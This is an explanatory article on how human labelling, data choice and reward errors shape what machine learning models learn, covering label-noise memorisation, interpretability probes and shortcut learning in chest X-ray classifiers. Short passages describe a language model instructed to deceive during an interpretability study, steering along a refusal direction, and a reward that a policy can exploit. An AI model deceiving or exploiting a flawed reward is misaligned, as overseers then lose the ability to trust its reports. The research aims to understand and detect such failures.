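# How Errors in Human Supervision Shape What Machine Learning Systems Learn

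## Where human input enters a learning system

Machine learning is the practice of building programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or the next word. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to improve a measured quantity called the training signal. People help shape nearly every version of this signal by writing labels, picking pictures, comparing answers and setting tests. They also make mistakes, and a network has no separate access to what they meant. What it learns from a mistake depends on the pattern of the mistake and on where it entered the process.

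### Three kinds of training signal

In supervised learning, an external teacher supplies the right output for each example. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Love, 2026) gives the example of a radiology student who looks at a mammogram, decides whether it shows a tumour, and then hears the correct answer. A network in the student's place outputs a probability of "tumour", and its loss measures how far its outputs are from the labels. For inputs xᵢ, labels ỹᵢ and a model f, training looks for weights that make the average of loss(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ) small. This formula measures error against the label somebody wrote down, not against the patient's true condition.

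Unsupervised learning uses no labels. Given unlabelled mammograms, a clustering program would group them by visual similarity, and the groups, as Love notes, might or might not correspond to tumours. Large models mostly rely on a variant, self-supervised learning, in which the training procedure makes its own labels by hiding part of the data and scoring the model on how well it predicts the hidden part. A language model learns this way from ordinary text, and is scored on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. No annotator takes part, but the calculation is the same as in supervised learning. Love therefore places the categories on a continuum by treating the label as one more feature to predict. A learner that predicts only the label is supervised, one that gives every feature equal weight is unsupervised, and many other weightings are possible between the two.

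In reinforcement learning, the system receives a score, called the reward, instead of the right answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The program repeatedly observes the temperature and switches the heater on or off, earning a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It begins by switching at random, and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. Formally, training seeks the policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions) with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because the reward depends on what the model does, a fault in it has no effect until the model's own behaviour triggers it, whereas a wrong label is in the dataset regardless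 of the model's behaviour.

One system can receive human input at several stages, as in Lambert's account of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, the model learned to predict the next word in web text. Fine-tuning, the shorter later stage aimed at particular behaviour, began with roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. OpenAI then collected human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with a reward derived from those comparisons.

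### The channels

Human input enters a learning system most directly through labels, since the training loss is computed from them, including any the annotator got wrong. Researchers use the term "label noise" for wrong labels in a dataset, whether or not the errors follow a pattern.

The human input in the choice of data is harder to see. *Position* (Lao, 2026), a paper on computer vision without labels, shows the results of plain image searches for "tiger" and "cup". The tigers mostly stand in the centre of the frame in standard poses, and many of the cups have their handles on the right. Photographers and web users created these patterns before any algorithm processed the pictures.

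People also decide which items belong together. Contrastive learning, a common self-supervised method, trains a network to produce similar encodings for two altered copies of the same picture and different encodings for different pictures, so somebody has to choose the alterations. Mirror-flipping is harmless for most objects, but Lao points out that it can reverse the meaning of a road sign. When a dataset pairs images with captions, each pairing is a human statement about what the image shows.

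Validation data are labelled examples that engineers hold out from training and use to tune settings, decide when to stop, or choose between finished models. Wrong labels in these data can make a worse candidate score higher, so they affect which candidate engineers choose without directly changing any weights. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect label errors, warns that such errors can invalidate common ways of selecting models.

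In reinforcement learning, the oldest channel for human input is a reward that the designer writes by hand. This reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The thermostat's reward has no term for wear on the heater, so a policy that switches the heater on and off every few seconds loses no reward as long as the room stays warm. This kind of mismatch between the reward and the intended outcome is called reward misspecification.

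Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models turned to human ratings. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred outputs higher scores, which then serve as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Lambert adds that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, while here the designer builds it. This gives the designer more control, but it also means that the language model earns reward for matching tastes the raters happen to share.

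Human input also enters through answer keys and tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier, which is a program or model that marks outputs right or wrong, checks a mathematical answer against a key or runs generated code against tests. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about 10,000 prompts this way in its last stage of training, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method at large scale for its reasoning model R1. The marking is automatic, but people write the key, the tests and the program that compares them with the output.

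### Is any learning free of human supervision?

Human input enters a learning system in so many ways that some writers conclude unsupervised learning does not exist. The blog essay *The illusion of unsupervised learning* gives the strongest version of this argument, counting as supervision anything that steers a model in a particular direction, including the data, the type of model and the formulation of the problem. Even in clustering, which seems to need no teacher, the groups depend on the space in which an expert places the points. Mammograms arranged by overall brightness, for example, would cluster differently from mammograms arranged by tissue texture. The essay suggests that choosing the space is as much a form of supervision as labeling the data.

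Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, but they disagree about new cases, so something other than the examples has to favour one rule over another. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that learning and generalisation are impossible without either supervision or inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some rules over others. In an engineered system, people chose most of those preferences or chose the procedure that produced them.

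An obvious objection is that a word that applies to every case can't distinguish between them. The essay more or less accepts this and calls the usual categories of little value at best. Lao is more moderate. He keeps the standard definition of unsupervised learning, agrees that learning without assumptions is neither feasible nor desirable, and asks authors to disclose their assumptions: where the data came from, how they were filtered, which alterations the method treats as irrelevant, and whether the pretraining was tuned on the evaluation data. He also grants that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion and need not reflect human bias.

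Lao's most concrete evidence concerns DINO, a family of self-supervised image models. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose with more training pictures as long as the pictures centred on single objects, but fell when the larger dataset included more generic scenes. Lao attributes the drop to a mismatch between the data and a training objective that assumes one main object per image. ImageNet's pictures also centre on objects, so part of the drop could come from testing on ImageNet.

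Training without labels still takes in human judgements, some of them lopsided or wrong, and people are less likely to look for these faults when the name "unsupervised" suggests that nobody was involved. Not every human influence on the result is an error, however. Choosing a space for clustering steers the result, but the choice can be a mistake only if the task has a right answer.

### Reading what a model has learned

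A change in behaviour shows that training had an effect, but not what the model now encodes. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The input's representation is the pattern of activations that encodes it. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, often as a direction φ in the space of activations. If h(x) stands for the activations on input x, the projection φ·h(x) measures how strongly the feature is present.

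In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the hypothesis behind this as h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, meaning that activations are roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. They regard it as a good approximation in some settings and list counterexamples. They also reserve the word "feature" for structures that influence behaviour, so their definition assumes an influence that only experiments can establish. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) prefer a purely geometric definition, which separates what a model encodes from what it uses.

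A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher names in advance. The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, collects its activations h on inputs where the property is known, and fits a simple classifier, g(Wh + b), to predict the property from them. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property. Since a probe can also succeed by memorising, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting a second probe to random labels and comparing their accuracy.

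A sparse autoencoder can be trained without anyone naming a property in advance. Models seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands the activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero on any given input, and rebuilds h from z. Its usual training loss is ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the rebuilding step. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises having many entries active. Each entry of z then has its own direction in the activations. People name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. This step is a weak point because, as Joshi and colleagues note, automatic descriptions of such features can score well even on random structure.

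Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas probes and autoencoders only observe them. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, h̃ = h + αv, and watches the output. The direction may come from a probe, an autoencoder, or the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The reverse operation, ablation, removes a direction's contribution and checks whether the behaviour changes.

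The intervention matters because a probe can recover a feature that plays no part in the model's answers. Later layers use only some directions, and information can be left over from earlier processing or from pretraining. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of the resulting models recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

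Much of that came from pretrained word representations. With random representations instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance. In an artificial version, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe detected it well above chance even though it was pure noise.

In a more recent experiment on individual features, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each one. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked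 high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

The researchers picked the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so these features were bound to do well. The 6% is more informative because it means that alignment with an accurate probe was a poor guide to what drove the output, though better than nothing. The shared features also did not restore honesty. In one sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "true" to "false".

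A probe's failure to read a feature also doesn't show that the model isn't using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from activations at those positions, but they had no influence on the model's count.

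Steering a model along one direction can disturb several features at once, or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of result can establish. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither shows that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Barez and colleagues add that even a null result from ablation is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

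### Random and systematic errors

Supervision errors can be random or systematic, and which kind they are matters more than how many there are. A random error is independent of the input and the output once the right answer is fixed, as when an annotator misclicks equally often on every item. A systematic error depends on some property of the input or output, so a model can learn to predict it or, in reinforcement learning, to trigger it. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it passes one in ten wrong answers by chance, and systematic errors if it passes every wrong answer containing a certain phrase.

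A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference. Let y be the true label and s an irrelevant cue, such as a coloured mark in the corner of an image. Each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two are independent. The model takes both as inputs, computes the score a·y + b·s, and answers with the sign of the score. Training starts from a = b = 0 and uses the squared loss ½(ỹ − a·y − b·s)², where ỹ is the annotator's label. The first step moves (a, b) in proportion to the average of ỹ × (y, s), the annotator's label times the input.

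Suppose a careless annotator flips 10% of labels at random. The product ỹ·y is +1 on 90% of items and −1 on 10%, so it averages 0.8. The product ỹ·s averages 0 because y and the flips are both unrelated to s. The weights move in proportion to (0.8, 0).

Suppose a copying annotator labels 80% of items correctly and copies s on the other 20%. Half of the copied labels are right by luck, so 10% of all labels are wrong, as before. The average of ỹ·y is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the average of ỹ·s is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the weights move in proportion to (0.8, 0.2). Only the copying annotator teaches the model to use the mark, even though the error rate is the same.

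With squared loss, training also ends at exactly these values. Both trained models answer every item correctly, because 0.8 outweighs 0.2, so testing accuracy with clean labels doesn't distinguish them. Probing for s doesn't either, because s is part of the input and perfectly readable in both. Changing s while holding y fixed does distinguish them, because it moves the score of the model trained on copied labels by 0.4 and leaves the other model's score unchanged.

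If the share of copied labels rises to 60%, 30% of labels are wrong and the weights become (0.4, 0.6). The model's answers then follow the mark and are wrong on half of all items, compared with 30% for the annotator. If 30% of labels are instead flipped at random, the weights are (0.4, 0) and the model still answers every item correctly.

This picture is simplified. The ratio of the weights can change after the first step. Under logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, the first step has the same direction, but copied labels are never wrong where y and s agree, so a + b grows without limit while a − b settles at log 4, about 1.4. With long enough training, the ratio of the two weights therefore approaches 1. With finite data, an average of ỹ·s that should be zero typically lands about 1/√n away from it over n examples, or 0.1 for a hundred examples. A large network can also memorise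 individual wrong labels, which a model with only two weights cannot do. And if s had tended to agree with y, the first step would have put weight on s even with perfect labels. Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to record, is called a shortcut.

Real networks also have to build y and s from pixels or words, rather than receiving them as two numbers. Some of the arithmetic still holds. For the two-layer network in *Complexity Matters* (2024), whose output starts at zero, the first update to each hidden unit is again an average of label times input, taken only over the inputs that activate the unit. In a related result, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) shows that the first update to the whole layer lies close to a single direction, which carries information about the training labels.

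Later steps are harder to analyse. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) argues informally that a network fits a spurious feature faster when the feature's frequencies in the two classes differ more. In the example with 10% errors, the copying annotator's labels leave the mark s = +1 on 60% of items labelled +1 and 40% of items labelled −1, while random flips leave both at 50%. None of these results covers a pretrained network, which may already encode s before it sees any faulty labels. Training on the errors then only has to connect that existing feature to the output.

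## Image classifiers trained on deliberately flipped labels

To study wrong labels, researchers often take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct and corrupt some of them on purpose, so that they know which examples are mislabelled and can follow them through training. Much of this work uses two small datasets, MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck). The flips are usually random.

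### Networks can fit any labels

In the best-known experiment, described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) removed every connection between picture and label by replacing all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. They then trained standard image classifiers without changing their settings. A small version of the Inception network matched 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

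These networks reached a low training error even on random labels, so the classical explanation for why a model does well on new data does not apply to them. That explanation holds that the model can express only fairly simple rules and so has no room to store chance details of the training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data. The usual restraints on training don't explain this either, since the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with them switched on.

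A standard network is therefore large enough to memorise every annotator's mistake. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks learned whatever real pattern remained in the data and memorised the corrupted labels.

### Simple patterns usually come first

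A network that eventually memorises all its training examples may still learn some earlier than others. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network from 100 random starting points for one pass through the data (an epoch) and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, while the examples differed much less with random data. The easy examples presumably share patterns that the network finds quickly.

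When Arpit and colleagues randomised some of the labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) changed a fixed share of MNIST labels to random wrong digits and trained a fully connected network for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate.

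| Labels flipped | Flipped examples classified as their true digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by the end of training the network predicted the flipped label for 96–98% of the mislabelled examples.

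In the 80% row, the network at its best was right more than four times as often as its labels. This was possible because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits, about 9% each, so the true digit, at 20%, was still the most common label for pictures of its kind. The scores in the last column are close to the share of labels that were right (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). A program that gave each test picture the label of the most similar training picture would score about the same. This suggests that the stored mistakes also affect similar new digits, although the totals alone can't prove it. The two-weight model in the previous section avoided this damage from random flips because it couldn't store individual examples.

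Baygorrea and Gomes also flipped every label to a wrong digit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The true digit was the only label that pictures of that digit never had, so even these wrong labels carried information about it.

Networks commonly learn correct labels before wrong ones, but the order depends on how training proceeds. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels first. The same happened in a three-layer network on MNIST when each update used the whole dataset. The proposed reason is that, under this kind of training, each wrongly labelled example can contribute a larger update.

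### What random labels teach

Even labels with no relation to the pictures change a network's features. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other pictures. The second stage was faster than training from scratch in one configuration, but slower in another that used different starting weights and a different number of random classes. In both configurations, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than with training from scratch.

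Training tends to enlarge weights, and larger weights alone can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues therefore shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, and the speed-up remained.

Maennel and colleagues explain this by saying that the first layer learns the statistics of the pictures. Small image patches vary more in some directions than in others, and the main directions of variation are the data's principal components. They proved, for normally distributed inputs, that training on random labels gives the first-layer weights, on average, the same principal components as the data. The proof uses symmetry. If the labels are random and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, only variation in the data can make one direction differ from another.

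To test whether this alignment caused the speed-up, they initialised a fresh network with random filters that had the same covariance as the trained ones. This reproduced almost all of the speed-up. They traced the slow-downs to later layers, where units had specialised on the first set of random labels and often became inactive on the new task. Wider layers reduced this problem.

### A theory in two stages

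Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, derive the order in which a network learns and memorises, using a network simple enough to analyse. Each example has two patches. One is the signal, yμ, where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector. The other is random noise, ξ, which differs for every example and has no relation to the label. In a photograph of an aeroplane, the wings would be signal and the pattern of clouds would be noise. Labels flip with probability τ₊ for positive examples and τ₋ for negative ones, both below one half.

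The network has two groups of hidden units. Activations in group j = +1 raise its score f, those in group j = −1 lower it, and the sign of f is the answer. Only the hidden weights change in training. Each training step adds multiples of the patches to them, so the weights of any unit always split into three parts:

w = w₀ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

Here w₀ is the starting value, γ measures how much of the signal the unit has learned, and ρᵢ measures how much of example i's noise it has learned. Only example i changes ρᵢ, but all examples share the signal, so correct labels increase γ and flipped ones decrease it.

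Let ỹ be the label on file, so that ỹf is positive when the network agrees with it. Averaged over units and up to a small error, the theory gives:

- for a correct label, ỹf ≈ γ + ρᵢ
- for a flipped label, ỹf ≈ ρᵢ − γ

In Stage I, f is close to zero and all examples affect the weights about equally. Most labels are correct, so γ grows. Han and colleagues assume a balance between signal strength, noise and number of examples under which γ is larger than every ρᵢ by the end of this stage. Both expressions then favour the true class, so the network predicts the true class for every training example, including those with flipped labels.

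Stage II follows from the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ỹf)), which weights each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^(ỹf)). Suppose that γ = 2 and every ρᵢ = 1. A correctly labelled example has ỹf = 3 and a weight of 0.047, while a flipped one has ỹf = −1 and a weight of 0.73, about 15 times as much. If one label in ten is flipped, the flipped examples together outweigh all the others (0.073 against 0.043). The signal coefficient stops growing for a while, and the noise coefficients of the flipped examples rise quickly. The training loss can approach zero only if ρᵢ overtakes γ on flipped examples. Han and colleagues prove that the loss gets arbitrarily small and that flipped examples whose ρᵢ exceeds γ make up a constant fraction of the training set.

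They also prove that test error at that point is at least 0.5·min(τ₊, τ₋), or 5% when one label in ten is flipped. The bound rests on the unusual assumption that each test image reuses a noise patch from the training set, with some fresh noise added. Half the training images are positive, and a share τ₊ of those have flipped labels, so a positive test image has probability 0.5·τ₊ of reusing a patch from a mislabelled positive image, in which case the memorised patch pushes the prediction towards the wrong class.

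Han and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that real test pictures often share irrelevant features with training pictures. I would still apply the bound only to new pictures that resemble a mislabelled one in some incidental detail. The argument gives no lower bound when the noise is entirely new, because in high dimensions such noise is nearly perpendicular to every stored patch.

The sequence also appeared in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles with 20% of labels flipped. The network's agreement with the flipped labels first dropped and then rose to 100%. Han and colleagues used SHAP, a method that assigns each pixel a share of the contribution to an answer. SHAP highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered parts of the background at epochs 81 and 121. These pixel maps don't establish that changing the background would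 change the answer, so they are weaker evidence about features than the small network's coefficients, which enter the score directly.

### Early stopping and small-loss selection

The theory supports two common remedies for label noise. One is early stopping, which ends training before memorisation sets in. At the end of Stage I, test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where d is the number of values in a patch, n is the number of training examples and C′ is a constant. This error is very small because the theory assumes that d is larger than n².

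The other remedy, small-loss selection, treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled. At the end of Stage I, ỹf is at least zero for correct labels and at most zero for flipped ones. The logistic loss at zero is log 2, about 0.69, so a threshold at that value separates the two groups perfectly. With the illustrative numbers above, the loss is about 0.05 for correct labels and 1.31 for flipped ones. Co-teaching relies on this kind of separation. It trains two networks at once, each on the examples that have a low loss under the other.

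Nobody can calculate the end of Stage I for a real dataset. Han and colleagues recommend the usual substitute, stopping at the highest validation accuracy, so the outcome also depends on the validation labels. In the MNIST experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, training to the last epoch, or until the training loss levelled off, gave test accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than at the best epoch. They also tested a stopping rule based on the shape of the network's predictions, which needs no validation data. It performed about as well as established rules when up to 40% of labels were flipped, but much worse at 60% and above.

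Memorisation also requires the same wrong label to recur. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training in which the random label noise keeps changing. Memorisation of noise levels off and fluctuates within a fixed range, while learning of the signal continues. The changing labels push ρᵢ in both directions, whereas a wrong label in a fixed dataset pushes it the same way on every pass.

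### Where the damage sits

None of this settles which part of an ordinary network holds the memorised labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, looked for an answer with a measure called Information Imbalance. Given two representations A and B of the same N pictures, one finds each picture's nearest neighbour in A and checks how that neighbour ranks by distance in B:

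Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

The value is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and about 1 if the two are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. It also depends on which representation comes first. Towns that are close on a map have similar latitudes, but towns at the same latitude may be far apart, so the map predicts latitude better than the reverse. When Δ(A→B) is smaller than Δ(B→A), Umar and colleagues call A the more informative representation. The calculation doesn't use the true classes, so a more informative representation in this sense may not be more useful for classification.

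They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST pictures and networks with four convolutional stages on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. For both datasets, they varied the width of the networks. They also replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, once, before training, and left the test labels unchanged.

As network width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes near the point where a network has just enough parameters to fit its training set, and label noise made it higher. Information Imbalance between the hidden layers of two networks with the same design and data but different starting weights followed the same curve, which means the two networks organised pictures less similarly around the peak.

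In small networks, hidden layers trained on noisy labels were slightly more informative than those trained on clean labels. Small MNIST networks also had lower test error when trained on noisy labels, while small CIFAR-10 networks showed little difference. Past the peak, the layers trained on clean labels were more informative. In very wide networks the difference disappeared, and the layers trained on clean and noisy labels predicted each other almost perfectly.

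Test error in the wide networks still depended on the noise, so the difference had to arise after the hidden layer. Umar and colleagues found it in the last layer, which turns hidden activations into one score per class. The hidden layer predicted well which images were neighbours in the final scores when labels were clean, but much less well when they were noisy, even in the widest networks.

I think this result is compatible with the theory of Han and colleagues, even though hidden weights store the noise in that theory. They fixed the output weights, so their network could store the noise only in the hidden weights. The theory is therefore no evidence about where memorised labels end up when every layer can change. The measurements also differ, since the coefficient ρᵢ tracks the noise in one training picture, whereas Umar and colleagues compared neighbours among 2,000 test pictures. Hidden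 weights could absorb a particular training picture without rearranging those neighbours.

Wide networks trained on noisy and clean labels may end up similar because training changed their hidden layers little in either case, rather than because they are robust to label noise. A very wide layer of random, untrained weights already preserves most of the relations between pictures. Umar and colleagues found that as their MNIST networks grew, hidden layers trained on clean labels and layers of random weights became equally informative and easier to predict from each other.

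Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) provide stronger evidence about the last layer in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They trained several kinds of image network on partly randomised labels, then used the same corrupted labels to fit probes to the layers. As the networks memorised, their test accuracy fell steeply, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers usually fell less and settled higher. Some of the probes' accuracy does not come from training the network, since one of the probes scored well above chance on networks with random starting weights.

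Ketha and Ramaswamy then used a linear probe of the last hidden layer to rewrite the output layer's weights. This raised test accuracy in many cases without further training. In those cases, the hidden layer held usable information about the true classes, but the trained output layer had used it poorly.

### Random labels against random features

Umar and colleagues also compared three hidden layers for MNIST: one trained on true labels, one trained on entirely random labels, and one left with random weights. They then trained a classifier on top of each layer, using the true labels. The layer trained on random labels gave lower test accuracy than the untrained layer, though the gap narrowed as the number of parameters per training example increased. They attribute the gap to information about the random labels that remains in the weights.

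Maennel and colleagues found that training on random labels sped up later training, which seems to contradict this result. But in their VGG16 example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower too. They also let the whole network keep changing during later training, whereas Umar and colleagues tested the hidden layer without training it further.

In another experiment, Maennel and colleagues built filters from the statistics of the pictures, without using random labels, and made them the starting weights of a small convolutional network. After 1,000 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 56%, compared with 53% from ordinary random weights. Alignment with the data is therefore useful, and the harm probably comes from specialising on meaningless labels. In a deep network these two effects can occur in different layers, but the MNIST networks of Umar and colleagues had only one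 hidden layer for both. This difference in depth would reconcile the results, but the comparison with random features covers only MNIST, so the explanation remains a guess for deeper networks.

### Human mistakes in CIFAR-10N

Human annotators don't flip labels at random. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Three people labelled each picture to create the dataset CIFAR-10N. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and labels chosen by majority vote were wrong 9.03% of the time. A deliberately bad version of the dataset, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, has an error rate of 40.21%.

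Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than most other pairs. A simulation can copy that pattern by changing the labels of randomly chosen trucks to "automobile" at the observed rate. To test whether the workers' mistakes were also random within each class, Wei and colleagues divided the pictures of each class into five groups of similar appearance. Error patterns differed between the groups by much more than in simulated labels with the same confusion rates. The workers' mistakes were therefore systematic, because they depended on the picture as well as its class.

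The simulated labels can be compared directly with the human ones because they match in how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. With ordinary training, a ResNet-34 network was always less accurate when trained on the human labels. The gap was 4.35 percentage points for the majority vote and 9.00 for the bad version, where accuracy was 77.7% with human labels and about 86.7% with simulated ones. Wei and colleagues also found that the network memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong simulated ones, and they attributed this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures.

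The two-stage theory suggests why this could matter. To fit a random flip, the network has to memorize the noise in one picture. But if a truck looks like a car, the label "automobile" agrees with features that many other pictures share, so the network can fit it while still learning general patterns. Such a mistake might never have a high loss, and early stopping might come too late to keep the network from learning it. Han and colleagues state that their analysis excludes errors that depend on the example.

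Still, remedies developed on synthetic flips transferred better than expected from this argument. DivideMix, which selects probably clean examples and also uses the rest, reached 92.6% on the bad version of CIFAR-10N, close to the 92.9% of ordinary training on clean labels. The comparison favours DivideMix, which used two networks and extra data augmentation. Its results on human and simulated labels differed by less than half a point. Another method, ELR, which adds a term to the loss to discourage memorisation, did slightly better on the human labels than on the simulated ones. For ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the gap between human and simulated labels was only 1.2 points.

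Synthetic flips therefore show fairly well how a network memorises an isolated mistake, but they can understate how much human mistakes harm ordinary training. Human error rates also count some correct answers as errors. For example, several CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

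## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned to look for chest drains

A classifier can learn the wrong thing from correct labels. The best-studied example is detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on X-rays taken while it is in place.

### Labels mined from reports

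Crowd workers can't diagnose X-rays, and radiologists' time is expensive, so in *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) took labels from reports that radiologists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already written. Their collection had 108,948 chest X-rays from 32,717 patients. Most of the studies below use a later version, which has 112,120 X-rays.

Two programs searched each report for disease names. Many mentions rule a disease out, as in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", and simple pattern matching can miss that "clear of" applies to the whole list. Wang and colleagues parsed the grammar of each sentence and wrote rules that applied the negation to every disease in the list.

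They checked the method on hand-annotated reports from another collection. Of its pneumothorax labels, 90% were right, compared with 32% for an existing tool, and it found 82% of the true cases. But only 22 of these reports described a pneumothorax, so the percentages represent about 18 cases found, 4 missed and 2 false alarms. The check also compared the labels with the reports rather than with the images. Cheplygina (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, warns that the mined labels may not always match the image.

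### Correct labels with a misleading cue

The label is wrong if the program misses a negation and records a healthy lung as collapsed. The label "pneumothorax" is correct for a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a drain, but a classifier can use the drain as a shortcut. Correcting every wrong label would not fix this problem, which comes from how people chose the data. They used images from routine care, where many patients have already been treated, and a single label for treated and untreated patients.

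A small change to the earlier two-weight model shows the effect. In place of the true label y, the model now receives v, a sign in the lung that agrees with y on 75% of images. The cue s is +1 if a drain is visible and −1 if not, and agrees with y on 80%. Positive and negative images are equally common, v and s are independent once y is fixed, and every label is correct. Squared loss is then smallest when

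a + 0.3b = 0.5 and 0.3a + b = 0.6,

which gives a weight of about 0.35 on the lung sign and 0.49 on the drain. The drain always outweighs the lung sign, so the model is right on 80% of images but misses every pneumothorax without a drain.

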